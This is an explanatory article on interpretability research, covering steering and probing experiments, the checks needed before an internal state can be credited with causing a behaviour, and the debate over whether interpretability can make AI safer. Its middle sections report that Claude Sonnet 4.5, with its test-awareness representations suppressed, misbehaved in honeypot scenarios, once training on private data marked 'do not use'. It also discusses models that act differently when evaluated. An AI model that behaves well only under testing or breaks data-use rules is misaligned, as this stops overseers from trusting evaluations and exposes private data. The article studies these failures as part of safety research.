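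In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because it could also cover explanations that most researchers would accept as correct. Information in a neural network is often spread over many directions, so a useful direction may well include a component that later layers ignore. They attributed the illusions found in real models to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions.

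Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a check that doesn't depend on settling what counts as an illusion. They compare the effect of copying along each learned direction with the effect of copying the whole activation, which involves no training and so transfers only what the network itself computed there. In the example, copying the whole activation has no effect, so the effect of copying along the diagonal direction should arouse suspicion. The rest of the activation lies along (1, −1)/√2, and copying that part alone gives (0, −1), which moves the output equally far the other way. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that when changes are small enough for the model to respond roughly linearly, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

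Distributed alignment search trains a direction so that patching along it produces the output the researcher wants. Patching along such a direction often has a larger effect than replacing the whole activation. On CausalGym, a benchmark for such methods, the published scores for distributed alignment search are typically two to three times those for copying the whole activation. On film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction learned just before the output had three times the effect of replacing the entire review.

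The training objective causes most of this excess, because the usual objective keeps rewarding larger effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of replacing the whole input, the effect measured just before the output came close to that target across fourteen models. A bigger change in the output is therefore poor evidence of having found the right direction, since it may only mean that the training optimised more strongly for a big change.

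### Information that doesn't correct the answer

Finding information inside a model doesn't guarantee that anyone can use it to improve the model's answers. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested this on 400 messages and invented cases about patients, 144 of which described a hazard such as an overdose. Qwen 2.5 7B recognised only 65 of the hazards. Yet a linear probe trained on its activations had an AUROC of 0.982, meaning that it would score a random hazard higher than a random harmless case about 98% of the time.

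The researchers tried to correct the missed hazards by steering. They also tested Steerling-8B, a model built to compute its answers through 33,732 named medical concepts that anyone can turn up or down.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen: vector from missed to detected hazards, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: random vector, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
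| Qwen: vector from missed to detected hazards, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Qwen: 20 autoencoder features for hazards | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Steerling: hazard concepts turned off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: random concepts turned off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |

Of these, only the strong vector clearly did more good than harm, and it still left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected. A similar vector at the layer before, at strength 5, corrected 16 and lost 5. With Steerling, turning the hazard concepts off worked best, which makes no sense if they do what their names suggest. Random concepts worked about as well. The table counts only hazards, so a vector that made the model raise the alarm about everyone would do very well on it. The effect on harmless cases therefore matters just as much.

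The evidence is weak for the 53-point gap that Basu and colleagues describe between the knowledge encoded in the model and its behaviour. They calculated the gap by subtracting the share of hazards detected from an AUROC, which measures something different. They also used a keyword search to judge whether each reply recognised the hazard, and a better search raised Qwen's measured detection rate from 45% to 73%.

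The probe's score may also overstate how well the model's internal states represent whether a case is hazardous. A physician had invented 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real patient messages. A probe that only distinguished invented cases from real messages would have an AUROC of about 0.83. The actual probe also reached 0.954 by layer 3 of 28, which suggests that much of the signal came from the choice of words.

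The failure of the autoencoder features is also hard to interpret. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change, but an intervention that was simply too weak would give the same zeros. They had trained the autoencoder on only 62,662 tokens, and an average of 1,455 features were active at once, compared with fewer than 300 in Anthropic's much larger autoencoders. Like the AxBench results, the study shows that detecting something well doesn't guarantee good steering, but better vectors or features might still work.

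### What would support a claim about mechanism

Each of these problems suggests something to check before concluding that an internal state produces a behaviour. The next table applies the checks to the claim that representations of tests made Claude Sonnet 4.5 behave well.

| Check | Result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Necessity: does removing the state weaken the behaviour? | In a few scenarios, but over 90% of honeypot replies stayed acceptable |
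| Sufficiency: does adding the state produce the behaviour? | Not tested, since the researchers only suppressed the vectors |
| Specificity: does the intervention leave other things alone? | Uncertain |
| Random directions: do they have less effect? | Yes, for the autoencoder features |
| Natural states: does the state go with the behaviour when nobody intervenes? | Yes, but weakly |
| Prediction: does the claim hold in new cases? | Partly |

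Sufficiency would be fairly easy to test. The early version of the model sometimes misbehaved without any steering, so researchers could strengthen the same vectors in that version and see whether it misbehaved less.

It is harder to show that an intervention changes only its intended target. A vector for "test" might also contain something like "behave ethically". Suppressing the vector could then cause misbehaviour even if awareness of tests had no effect. Anthropic can't rule this out but considers it unlikely, because the prompt pairs don't mention good or bad conduct. That argument is weaker for features labelled "Rationalism and AI safety" and "lessons or tests from fate or God".

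Suppression might also have damaged the model's reasoning in general. Anthropic raises this possibility for the scenario with the deleted files, where the steered model did not discuss what it was doing. But in another scenario, with the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, the model trained a system on private data marked "do not use". It wrote that this violated the policy, so in that case it could still identify the rule it was breaking.

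The random features are a better control for the chosen features, which had the same length, than for the four vectors from prompt pairs, whose lengths varied. A fairer control for those four would use random vectors of matching length, or vectors from prompt pairs that contrast something unrelated, such as formal and informal scenarios.

Steering almost certainly produces activations that no prompt could. Mishra and colleagues compare it to a brain–computer interface that moves a muscle from outside, and warn against treating a steered failure as evidence that users could cause the same failure with text. It therefore helps to check whether the same features correlate with behaviour in unsteered runs. Anthropic sampled ten replies to each honeypot from the early version of the model. Among replies that didn't mention a test, the activity of four of the suspected features predicted misbehaviour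 a little better than chance, but explained only a small part of the variation, so other factors must matter more.

The claim predicted some new cases better than others. Suppression had a small effect on research sabotage and none on financial crimes, and in some later models it mainly affected cooperation with misuse. A better test would use a model whose mechanism researchers already know because they trained it in. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a project of this kind, in which researchers trained models to act differently in evaluations. If suppression makes such a model act as it does outside tests, researchers have more reason to trust the method on models whose mechanism they don't know.

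Together, the checks support the claim that these representations help prevent misbehaviour in some test scenarios. They don't show that the model is hiding bad intentions, because, as Anthropic points out, noticing a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles.

### Is interpretability needed for safety?

Researchers who agree about these experiments still disagree about the value of interpretability, the study of how models work inside. Some consider it necessary for justified confidence that a model is safe, because good behaviour in tests can't rule out a model that behaves well only in tests. In the essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. The Sonnet 4.5 system card recommends white-box audits, which examine a model's internals,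 as a standard part of safety testing before the release of leading models.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives further reasons not to rely on behaviour and written reasoning alone. Some reasoning never appears in the text, and the models that judge Claude's behaviour are mostly from the same family, so they may share its blind spots. Internal methods can also have this second problem. For Mythos 5.1, a Claude model read the translated activations and decided which ones looked suspicious.

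Others doubt that interpretability can provide assurance. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in May 2025 that models are too complex to reduce to understandable mechanisms, and that years of work had produced little of practical use. That month Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI, though it could still be one safeguard among several. Basu and colleagues think that oversight based on interpretability "provides weaker guarantees than commonly assumed". They want regulators to ask for evidence that a tool helps people detect and correct errors, rather than assume that access to a model's internals is enough.

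A third group judges the methods by whether they solve practical problems. In December 2025 Nanda's team said it was moving away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. It would work on concrete problems where it could measure progress, and use simpler methods when they worked as well. A failed attempt at steering may still produce something useful by this standard. For example, Basu and colleagues suggest using their probe as a separate alarm that sends doubtful cases to a person. To justify this, they would have to show that the probe works better than an ordinary classifier that reads only the patient's message, since the classifier would be cheaper to run and need no access to the model.

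Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between finding a problem and showing that none exists. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment revealed a weakness in Anthropic's tests even though nobody fully understood the mechanism. A method that catches one hidden problem in ten would help a developer who would otherwise catch none, but it could not show that a model is safe.
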